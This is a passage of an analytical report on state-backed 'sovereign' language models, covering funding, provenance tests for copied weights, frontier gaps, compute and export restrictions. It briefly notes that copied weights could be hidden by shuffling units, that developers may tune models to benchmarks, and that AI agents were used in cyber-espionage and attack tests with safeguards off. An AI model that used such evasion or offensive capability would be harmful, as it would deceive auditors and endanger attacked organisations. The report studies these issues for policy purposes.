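| Swiss AI Initiative | CHF 20 million ($25 million) | 2025–2028 | 0.7% |
| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million ($44 million) | 2025–2028 | 1.3% |
| Singapore's language-model programme | S$70 million ($52 million) | Two years from December 2023 | 1.5% |

The Swiss figure excludes computing. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* mentions an initial grant of more than 10 million GPU-hours, worth about $25 million at $2.50 an hour. Even with that grant included, the Korean sum is about 70 times the Swiss one. South Korea's data budget alone is almost five times the three budgets in the table combined. Mistral's €3 billion, most of it probably private, is the only European sum in the same range as the Korean one.

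A small budget seems to encourage openness, since a university has no product to protect. The Apertus team used this openness to test its own model. It put passages from old books into the training data a known number of times and checked whether the model could recite them. Trained with the Goldfish method, the model mostly could not, even after 128 repetitions. Outsiders cannot run such a test on a model whose training data they have never seen. South Korea may find it hard to be as open, because the specialist data it wants to buy will probably come with licences that forbid publication.

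Published documents still need checking. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) graded the developers' published summary of training data, giving its general information 82 out of 100 for completeness but 48 for clarity. Hardly anyone will reproduce the main Apertus training run, because it would cost about $15 million at market prices. Researchers are much more likely to use the intermediate versions to study how the model changed during training.

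Romansh, the best example of a neglected language, has perhaps 60,000 speakers, far too few to interest a company that sells AI worldwide. Persoenlich.com's *Lia Rumantscha* (2026) reports that Apertus has become much better at translating into Romansh, and that the language's umbrella organisation says its own translation system helped. A large developer could do the same work for very little money, but it would need a reason to approach Romansh speakers.

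Switzerland could train a larger model. At the speed Alps reached when training Apertus, a training run the size of Mistral Large 4's would take about 18 million GPU-hours, or roughly a fifth of the machine's annual capacity. Thomas Schulthess, who directs CSCS, argues in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that a country can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous, and Alps runs on American chips. The more immediate constraint is that other scientists also need the chips. Apertus already takes a significant share of the public computing available, and Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about whether it should.

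## What makes a model sovereign

Switzerland depends on American chips, so Schulthess can call it digitally sovereign only if sovereignty does not require control of everything. In the broadest sense, a sovereign model is one that a country can build, run and change without another country's permission. None of the main state-backed developers fully meets that standard, because they all train on chips designed in the United States. People who call a model sovereign usually mean that its country controls some part of it, but they disagree about which part matters.

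Definitions have shifted even for a single company's models. Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, an early account of the South Korean company Naver's language model, describes sovereign AI as a way for a country or company to own and control its data. A foreign model on a local server could meet that definition. Naver's *HyperCLOVA X OMNI* (January 2026) defines sovereign AI as independently developing and operating AI that understands a nation's or region's culture, history and values, which is much harder to do with someone else's model. 이승현, the columnist who mostly defended the Korean ministry's scoring, argues in *독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는* (2026) that besides having a domestic model, a country must control the core technology and be able to afford to run the model.

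### What a country can control

Whoever selects the training data decides which languages and viewpoints go into a model. Engineers need the architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers) and the training code to build the next version. Anyone who has a copy of the trained parameters can run the model on suitable chips. Where the model runs determines which country's courts can order the operator to hand over data or switch it off. A licence may forbid users to change the model or sell access to it, even if they have all the files.

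In the table, "yes" means the developer or its country controls that part. Borrowing a published design still counts as "yes", since nobody can withdraw it.

| Model | Training data | Design and code | Trained parameters | Chips | Place of operation | Right to change and deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, Sarvam 105B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Falcon-180B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but trained on Amazon's cloud | Yes for TII, restricted for others |
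| Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly under Alibaba's terms |
| Sarvam-M | Only for the added training | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| A closed American model in a local data centre | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

An Emirati company would have had more legal freedom to sell access to Sarvam-M, an Indian adaptation of a French model, than to Abu Dhabi's own Falcon-180B. Upstage's Solar Open2, a finalist in the Korean contest's second round, is also under the company's own licence rather than a standard open one.

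### What "trained from scratch" means

A developer trains a model from scratch if every trained parameter starts at a random value and changes only through the developer's own training. The developer can still use a published architecture, open-source code and even another company's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, likewise treat two models as independent if their developers started from separate random parameters, even if one developer then trained its model on the other model's answers, a practice called distillation. A model can therefore meet the definition even if much of its ability comes from a foreign model.

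By contrast, a developer that starts from someone else's trained parameters can do a great deal of further work without meeting this standard. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) count two models as related even after trillions of tokens of further training. They also count models as related if one was derived from the other by pruning, which cuts a model down, or upcycling, which uses a small model's parameters to start a larger one.

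According to Digital Today, the Korean ministry's guidance describes a domestic model as one whose developer does everything from design to pre-training, which is a stricter requirement than starting from random parameters.

### How outsiders check

When two models have open weights, outsiders can compare the parameters directly to test whether the models were trained independently. Zhu and colleagues use the fact that engineers can shuffle the units inside a layer without changing the model's output, as long as they rearrange the connections to match. If two models started separately, unit 17 in one would resemble unit 17 in the other only by chance. A tester can make 99 shuffled copies of one model, then compare the original and each copy with the second model. If the original matches better than all 99 copies, the chance of that happening with independent models is 1 in 100. A faster version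 of the calculation gives much smaller probabilities. Among 210 pairs of models, it identified all 69 related pairs, including one with a model whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens.

A developer could hide a copy from this test by shuffling the copy's units. The researchers' second test pairs units by how they respond to text before comparing them, so it still works after shuffling and can show which layers came from another model. It does not give exact probabilities.

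Many other methods give only a similarity score, which is hard to interpret without scores for unrelated models. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) accused the Chinese company Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen-2.5 14B because a pattern in their attention parameters had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied it. The score is good grounds for suspicion, since *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) gives a range of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs. But confirming the accusation would take a second kind of evidence, because *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) found that a threshold of 0.92 on this kind of measure did not cleanly separate independent models from different-sized models in the same series.

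Testers can also use a model's parameters to detect whether it was merged from other models. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) describes an accusation that the City of Rio de Janeiro's Rio 3.5 model was a direct merge of two others, Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen3.5, and that the city had not initially credited Nex. Most merging methods take a weighted average of the parent models' parameters, so a tester can look for the proportions that best reproduce the merged model. On one merge with a published recipe, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the proportions to within 0.011.

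None of these comparisons detects distillation, because the new model's parameters have a separate origin.

Tokenizers are weaker evidence because a developer can copy a tokenizer and train everything else from random values, or replace the tokenizer of a copied model. Zhang and Goldstein account for replaced tokenizers by comparing the parameters for tokens that both models still have.

Training logs record a model's prediction error, or loss, during training. A model with random parameters gives every token about the same probability, so its initial loss should be close to the natural logarithm of the number of tokens in its vocabulary, or about 12.2 for 196,000 tokens. A model that started from copied parameters would normally begin with a far lower loss. A company could invent a log, but forging a full set of intermediate checkpoints would be harder, because outsiders can run each one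 and check whether the parameters change gradually. If the developer also publishes its data and code, as the Apertus team did, outsiders could repeat a short stretch of training and see whether they get close to the next checkpoint.

When a model's weights are closed, outsiders can examine only its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes checking whether a suspect model agrees with its alleged parent more often than with unrelated control models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) instead looks for traces of the order in which the alleged parent's developer presented its training text. This can work even if the developer discloses only part of that order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles, but it takes a lot of resources.

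### Upstage and the Chinese GLM model

On 1 January 2026, two weeks before the Korean contest's first evaluation, Ko Suk-hyun of the start-up Sionic AI alleged that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. KoreaTechDesk reports that he found a cosine similarity of 96.8 percent between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the numbers passing through each layer.

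Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. LayerNorm parameters are mostly positive, so almost any two lists of them do. For two unrelated lists with the same average *m* and the same standard deviation *s*, the expected similarity is about:

m² ÷ (m² + s²)

If the standard deviation is 23 percent of the average, the result is 0.95, even though the lists are unrelated. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting each list's average first.

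Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, replied the next day at a briefing for about 70 officials and people from the industry. He showed training logs and checkpoints and said the company had started from blank parameters. According to Digital Today, he also answered a claim about the tokenizer. Solar Open shared about 80,000 of its 196,000 tokens with GLM, or 41 percent, while he said models in the same family usually share more than 70 percent. The overlap is 53 percent of GLM's roughly 150,000 tokens, which is still below the 70 percent he cited.

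Kim's least convincing argument was that the disputed parameters made up only 0.0004 percent of the model, so the other 99.9996 percent was completely different. Ko compared only the LayerNorm parameters, so the comparison didn't show whether the rest were similar or different.

A re-analysis by Sionic AI, which had made the accusation, did the most to settle the dispute. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* reports a correlation of about 0.01 between the LayerNorm parameters of Solar and GLM, no higher than for an unrelated Microsoft model. The correlation between GLM and INTELLECT-3, which was developed from GLM, was about 1. Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm alone could not show whether Solar was derived from GLM. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the science minister thanked both companies' chief executives.

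Upstage had reused some open-source code for running the model, and it corrected the licence notice. The ministry later confirmed that Upstage had designed and trained its model itself, and treated the attribution problem as an ethical shortcoming rather than a technical failure. Upstage's logs and checkpoints support that finding better than the LayerNorm numbers do, because a low correlation in so few parameters cannot show that Upstage trained the whole model itself.

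### Naver's borrowed encoder

The accusation against Naver Cloud was correct. The company had reused Qwen's vision encoder, which turns images into numbers that the language model can process. Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reports a cosine similarity of 99.51 percent between Naver's encoder and Qwen's. This is stronger evidence of reuse than a high cosine similarity was for Upstage, because an encoder's main parameters usually average close to zero. Analysts also found a high correlation, and Naver openly said in its technical report that it had used existing parameters for video and audio.

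Naver did not deny borrowing the encoder but argued that it didn't matter. In The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, a company representative called the encoder a compatible tool that Naver could later replace with its own. In *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) add in Naver's defence that the government was at first unclear about which open-source parts contestants could use.

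Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung gave the ministry's reasons in a question-and-answer session in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026). He said that a team must initialise and train the weights itself, but also that outside encoders are common and the problem was that Naver used one without updating its weights. These tests differ, because Naver could have passed the latter by training Alibaba's encoder a little further, even though the encoder still would not have been trained from scratch. Ryu promised more specific standards for the second round, with scores that depend on how much of the training a team does itself.

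Graded scoring makes sense because a borrowed encoder creates much less dependence than a borrowed language model. Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (June 2026) describes a small model for military use that includes the company's own vision encoder. This supports Naver's claim that it could replace the borrowed encoder. It also suggests that the company could have avoided elimination at a fairly modest cost if it had known the rule.

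### Models that openly start from foreign ones

Sarvam was open about basing Sarvam-M on Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, Mistral Small. The "M" stands for Mistral. Critics objected that a company with a government mandate and access to GPUs should have built its own model, and Business Today (2025) reports that some questioned the need for another fine-tuned model when so many already existed.

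The model's results are a fair answer to that criticism. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* reports that the added training improved scores on Indian-language benchmarks by an average of 20 percent. On school mathematics problems in Indian languages written in Roman letters, the score rose from 44 to 82 percent. The score for general knowledge in English fell by about one point.

Sarvam used other companies' models to write example answers for training, and found that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 wrote the best ones in formal Indian languages. An automated check for political and cultural bias then flagged about 0.5 percent of the examples. One answer to a question about redrawing American electoral districts explained China's principle of non-interference. Sarvam replaced some of the flagged answers using R1 1776, a version of R1 that the American company Perplexity had retrained. Because the bias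 was in the generated examples, a developer that trains a model from scratch also has to check for it if it uses such text.

K2 Think, which MBZUAI and G42 released in September 2025, was open to the same objection as Sarvam-M. The researchers started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which they named in their technical report, and trained it to reason. MBZUAI later trained K2-V2 from scratch, moved K2 Think onto that base in January 2026 and called the result fully sovereign. K2 Horizon continued this approach.

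AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, then built later versions on Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the Swiss Apertus. It includes the base in the model's name, as in Qwen-SEA-LION, so it can't easily be accused of hiding it. The team depends on foreign developers for each base, but not on any one of them, because it can reuse its regional data and tests when it switches to another developer's model.

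### Training from scratch or adapting

Kan and colleagues make a strong case for training from scratch. They point out that open-weight licences are becoming more restrictive. For example, a business that earns more than $20 million a year from offering models as a service must negotiate a separate agreement to serve Moonshot's Kimi K3. Developers may also stop publishing their weights, which would leave users in 2028 with a model from 2027. They conclude that a country can fully remove these risks only by pre-training its own model and running it on its own GPUs.

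Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University adds that the Korean project is meant for core national infrastructure, where technological dependence is a risk. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University disagrees that the central test should be whether a model was built "from scratch". He told Digital Today that the right to modify and operate a model independently is what matters. On his view, a permissive licence and a copy of the weights are enough. He seems to be right about services already in use, since Alibaba cannot delete a Qwen model from a Korean server.

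Adapting is also far cheaper. Sarvam selected 3.7 million training examples for Sarvam-M. If it trained on all of them four times, at an average of 2,000 tokens each, the compute comes to:

6 × 24 × 10⁹ parameters × 3 × 10¹⁰ tokens ≈ 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

At the speed and market price assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100s, that would cost about $7,500, compared with $1.3 million for the main training run of Sarvam 105B. Neither figure includes reinforcement learning, failed experiments or salaries, and writing and scoring the examples probably cost Sarvam more than training on them. Kan and colleagues put the full computing cost of Motif 3, including experiments, at about $15 million, which is a lot for a start-up but not for a government.

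The results of the two approaches are harder to compare. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives the from-scratch models 18 and 12 on the Intelligence Index, against 8 for Sarvam-M. But the newer models benefited from almost a year of improvements in methods, and an adapted version of a strong 2026 model might have beaten both. The main gain for Sarvam was control. In *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, Sarvam AI argues that building every stage itself gave it direct control over data quality and how the models' abilities developed. A developer that adapts Mistral Small cannot remove anything from Mistral's original training data or find out exactly what was in it.

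Developers can build skill by adapting existing models as well as by training from scratch. Sarvam released an adapted model before its big from-scratch ones, and Upstage built an earlier Solar model from Mistral's parameters. A team that adapts a model learns to prepare examples, run reinforcement learning and test the results, but not to assemble trillions of tokens or keep a long training run stable. A country would need those last two skills if foreign developers stopped publishing good models.

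That is a good reason to keep at least one team in practice at pre-training, but not to require every public service to use its model. A health ministry that needs a Tamil chatbot this year would usually do better to adapt the best model whose licence allows it. If developers stopped releasing open weights, the ministry could keep using its copy while the pre-training team worked on a replacement.

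## How far the models are from the frontier

People usually measure the gap between AI models by benchmark scores, by how many months one is behind the other, or by training compute. State-backed developers are behind the best American companies on all three measures, but how far behind depends heavily on the measure.

### Scores on a common benchmark

Artificial Analysis made its Intelligence Index much harder during 2026, so a score means little without its version and date. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Upstage's closed model Solar Pro 4 a score of 42 in August. It reported 27 on a later version, and its *Solar Pro 4* listed 14 by November. MBZUAI's flagship, K2 Horizon, scored 37.8 on an earlier version, according to LLMBase's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, which copies Artificial Analysis's results. By late October its score was 31, according to Artificial Analysis's *Análisis de inteligencia,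 rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. Edaily reported that Motif 3 scored 47 on version 4.1.1, so that score can't be compared with one from November.

The table uses version 5.0, which replaced the earlier tests around the start of November. Raschka (2026) describes this version as nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Most of the table's scores come from LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*.

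| Model | Country | Weights | Score, November 2026 | Share of top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | United States | Closed | 64.8 | 100% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Open | 46.6 | 72% |
| Inkling 2 Small | United States | Probably open | 30.7 | 47% |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Open | 26.1 | 40% |
| K2 Horizon | UAE | Open | 16–18 (estimate) | 25–28% |
| Solar Pro 4 | South Korea | Closed | 14 | 22% |

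The K2 Horizon figure assumes that the model's October score and Solar Pro 4's 27 came from the same version, and that the new tests lowered both scores by a similar amount. Inkling 2 Small counts as open-weight only if its American developer, Thinking Machines, published the weights as it did for the first Inkling. If not, the best American open-weight model is probably Meta's Muse Spark Open, at 24.9. Upstage's contest entry is a different model from Solar Pro 4, Solar Open2, which scored five points lower in August. Motif 3 scored five points higher than Solar Pro 4 that month, but the state no longer supports Motif.

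South Korea's 95 percent target would require a score of 61.6 on this version. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, at 61.5, would just miss it.

The comparison has to be looser for the other countries. Sarvam 105B scored 18 on an easier version of the benchmark early in 2026, so it would probably score in single digits now. The larger Apertus trailed Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024, on most of the tests its own team ran. In Japan, Noetra's first model only has to match the open models that companies already use.

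The scores in the table also depend on how long each model is allowed to work on an answer. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62.2 at its highest setting and 45.7 at its lowest, which is slightly below Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. A buyer with a limited budget may therefore face a smaller gap than the one between the top scores.

Points on the index are not equal steps in ability either. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has the even spacing of a thermometer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, offers a partial remedy. It combines results from many benchmarks to estimate a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each test. The expected score is then

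score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *a* measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose *a* is 1 and one model's capability is one unit above another's. On a test where the weaker model gets 50 percent, the stronger one gets 73. If the test becomes three units harder, they get 5 and 12 percent. The gap in points shrinks from 23 to 7, while the weaker model's share of the stronger one's score falls from about two-thirds to two-fifths. Neither model has changed.

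The index's tasks are mostly in English, so it also barely measures performance in national languages, where results are mixed. PLaMo-100B beat American models on the Japanese benchmark Jaster, but the larger Apertus model lost to China's Qwen2.5 on questions about Switzerland. The domestic model's own developers reported each result, which makes the Swiss one more convincing because it was unfavorable to their model.

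### Months behind

A model's lag in months is how long ago the best available model first reached the same level, which is hard to measure. Artificial Analysis' *Solar Pro 4 vs. o3* gives Upstage's Solar Pro 4 a score of 42 on the August version of the index, well above the estimated 31 for OpenAI's o3. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so by that measure Upstage was less than sixteen months behind. Magnolfi estimated that Apertus was about two years behind at launch.

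A lag of the same number of months now represents a larger gap in capability than it used to. The top score on Epoch AI's capability index, which uses the same kind of scale as the Rosetta Stone paper, grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. At the new pace, a six-month lag is about as large a gap as an eleven-month lag was at the old one. Release dates also understate the lag, because the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released.

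Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, and that no later model has led for much more than three months. A developer that plans to match a particular model will usually find that another has taken the lead by the time it catches up.

Country rankings do not show the size of these gaps. According to Kim (2026), Artificial Analysis called South Korea a clear third in *AAII* in August, behind the United States and China. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential AI adviser, put it second for open-weight models, ahead of the United States. Kan and colleagues agreed that Motif 3 beat the best American open-weight models of the time. But American companies mostly keep their strongest models closed, so their open-weight models are much easier to beat. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and in November they held the first twelve entries in Artificial Analysis'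 *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*.

### The compute calculation

Nvidia advertises about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for a B200 at 16-bit precision. Its more impressive figure of 4.5 × 10¹⁵ assumes that half of the model's weights are zero and that the chip can skip them, which developers rarely arrange in training. If 1,000 chips run for six months at 40 percent of the lower figure, the total is:

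1,000 chips × 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Ten thousand chips would do about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The first total would be 1.6 × 10²⁵ at the speed of Mistral's slightly faster chips. All these figures assume that every chip works on one training run for the full six months without breaking down.

A real Korean run, Upstage's Solar Open2, did far less. Upstage reports about 2 million B200 hours, 12 trillion tokens and 15 billion active parameters, which implies about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total and 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, or 7 percent of the advertised peak. Some of the hours probably went to later training that the token count leaves out, so the chips' actual rate may have been higher. But at the calculated rate, 10,000 B200s would perform only about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months.

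The table compares these figures with 10²⁶ FLOP. Except for Apertus, whose team published its own figure, the model totals are estimates.

| Model or allowance | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 7.4 × 10²³ | 0.7% |
| Solar Open2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1% |
| K2 Horizon flagship | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2% |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 7% |
| 1,000 B200s for six months | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 14% |
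| Mistral Large 4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20% |
| 10,000 B200s for six months | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 140% |

The threshold matters because Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of them had advanced the frontier, and some had used considerably less than 10²⁶, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These totals include later training as well as pre-training (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

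South Korea's planned 10,000 Vera Rubin chips, which are faster than B200s, could do as much arithmetic in six months as went into most of the year's Claude models. That makes the frontier look closer than most people assumed. But in a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argues that a claim about most models is consistent with the largest ones, including Fable, having used more.

Training compute is also a poor guide to a model's quality. Falcon-180B used more compute in 2023 than K2 Horizon did in 2026, but would score lower on almost any current test.

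### Why matching one training run is not enough

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, IT之家 reports. He also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals. If so, another developer could use as many operations as Anthropic and get a weaker model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a team using year-old methods would need about 6 × 10²⁶ operations to match what a leading company gets from 10²⁶.

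Finding better methods takes experiments, which need their own chips. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress to algorithms and counts computing power for experiments among the inputs. A team that gives all its chips to one six-month run cannot use them for experiments first. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation as one of three measures because the final run alone does not show how much a company is investing in its next model.

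A state can buy data and hire people more easily than it can acquire algorithms, but the Korean government committed little money to either. Kan and colleagues report that in the contest's first round, it spent about $45 million on data, most of which all the teams shared. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit from abroad, and only Upstage accepted. Motif built its model with fewer than 30 people, so a small team can build a good open-weight model. It is much more doubtful that a group that size could run the many parallel projects behind a frontier model.

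The gap may also widen as AI does more of the research on algorithms, which McCandlish expects to speed up progress even if training runs do not grow much. A Korean or Emirati team can pay to use the best public models in its own research, but it can't use the stronger ones that American companies have not yet released.

Training after pre-training also affects capability. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A state-backed developer could therefore match a rival's pre-training and still produce a much less capable model.

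Pre-training is improving quickly too. OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). OpenAI measured the loss only on its own code, so the change may be smaller for other text.

### Tuning to the benchmarks

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on material that resembles the tests, without making it much better at anything else. In South Korea, Motif was suspected of this, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. 안 reported that the ministry also consulted its expert assessments before deciding that the competition had been fair.

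That answer clears Motif of the crudest form of cheating, in which a model memorises a test by seeing the questions or close copies of them. But a developer can also improve its score without any memorisation by buying thousands of new exercises in the same style, and it is hard to say where ordinary training ends and tuning for the test begins. *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, from MBZUAI's institute IFM, arranges K2 Horizon's results by the index's categories. This isn't improper, but it suggests that the index influences what developers work on.

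Kan and colleagues acknowledge that Motif 3 may have been tuned to the benchmarks, but they still trust a ten-point lead because gaps that large have almost always reflected a real improvement. Users' low ratings cannot settle whether the improvement is real, since Kan and colleagues also report that none of the user testing was blind.

A model tuned to the index's old tests should lose ground on new ones, so new versions of the index provide a rough check for such tuning. Solar Pro 4 scored 27 on an earlier version, well above average for its price class, but 14 on version 5.0, below the median of 21. Its strengths may have been mainly in the older tests, but newer rivals had also joined the class. A slow service may have contributed too, since Solar Pro 4's time per task had risen from 8.6 minutes in August to 65.4 minutes.

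A government could get better evidence by testing models on tasks that no developer has seen. It could collect real questions from its own offices, in its own languages, keep them private, and have graders score answers from domestic and foreign models without knowing which model wrote which answer. This would cost very little compared with training a model, and it would measure the gap on the work the government wants done.

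## The case for a national model and the objections

A government that tested its domestic model and found it well behind could still have a reason to pay for it, because a test score does not measure the risk of losing access to the better foreign one. The usual argument for a national model has five premises:

1. A country will need highly capable AI for its economy and security.
2. Foreign suppliers may restrict or withdraw it.
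3. Open-weight models are not an adequate fallback.
4. A domestic developer can reach a useful level at a bearable cost.
5. Having such a developer reduces dependence.

Supporters of a national model conclude that the state should fund one. But their argument only works if the model a country can afford is capable enough to meet its needs. A cheap model that translates documents well does not help a country that needs to find flaws in its power grid's software before an attacker does.

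### What a country needs AI for

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues for a national model on security grounds. Attackers can get strong models through stolen accounts or open weights, so a country that loses legal access may have weaker tools than the people attacking it. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent for an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. Companies in a country that loses access also lose productivity.

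Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs and deciding which software to patch first, does not need the best model. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings like default passwords. They think money spent fixing these failings almost certainly buys more protection today than money spent training a model. The first premise is therefore easy to accept for good AI in general, but it holds for the very best AI mainly in a few tasks, above all finding flaws that nobody knows about yet.

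### The Mythos restriction

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. After it had found thousands of them, the company limited it in April 2026 to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* puts the number of organisations at roughly 200, including the US government. Institutions in about 15 countries eventually got access, according to Fortune (2026).

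In late April South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the government was actively approaching Anthropic about joining Project Glasswing (The Asia Business Daily, *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"*). By 13 May he was saying that the real question was whether South Korea could build a model on a par with Mythos (The Asia Business Daily, *Rather Than Joining Anthropic's Project, Korea Should Develop AI Models Like 'Mythos'*). In early June Anthropic admitted a few Korean organisations to the project, including Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency.

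The Korean organisations had access for less than two weeks. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards for general use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a way around Fable's safeguards, and objected that other public models could find the same flaws. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reports that the order also cut off the Korean organisations, although some early users elsewhere kept the preview version.

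Foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July, after nineteen days. French President Emmanuel Macron had warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. South Korean President Lee Jae Myung compared the situation to letting someone else guard your front gate when they might throw it open in a bad mood and leave. He told ministers to plan on losing access to Mythos, according to *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발"* (서, 2026).

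The supply shock was sudden but narrow. Anthropic's other models kept working, as did OpenAI's and Google's, so most customers lost the best tool but could fall back on the second best. The order shows that Washington can withdraw a model within hours, even from allies, but it is weaker evidence that Washington would withdraw all American models at once. Still, the restrictions did not end in July. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported after the order was lifted that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models. Ha Jung-woo, who became South Korea's AI policy chief in August, warned that the controls could return at any time (Nam, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, 2026).

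Bae also worries about price, asking in 서 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속...피지컬AI 3년 내 성과"*, whether Koreans could keep using foreign services that became 20 or 100 times more expensive. This is less convincing than the fear of a cut-off, because a supplier that raised its prices that much would lose most of its customers to rivals or open-weight models, as long as such alternatives exist.

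### Open-weight models as a fallback

In a Facebook post of 30 September, Bae wrote that South Korea had to take seriously the fact that many workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models. He meant this as a reason to improve the national models, but it also shows that users with a choice found a free foreign model good enough, or at least better than the domestic ones.

The June order probably made such models more attractive. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expected much of the world to prefer them, at least on the margin (Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026)). CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, points out that no country can suddenly ban an open model everywhere.

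Depending on Chinese models raises three main worries. Users cannot easily check how a Chinese developer trained a model or what biases it has. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing future models. And the US government, which was reportedly considering its own restrictions in July, might put pressure on allies that use Chinese models. A government could instead choose a Western model such as Inkling, which Thinking Machines released that month with 975 billion parameters and a permissive licence, but Atlantic Council researchers note that it trails the leading Chinese models.

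Open-weight models are also weaker than the best closed ones at the task that made Mythos valuable. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. Kimi K3 got all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in six or seven. In a test on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, the best closed models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

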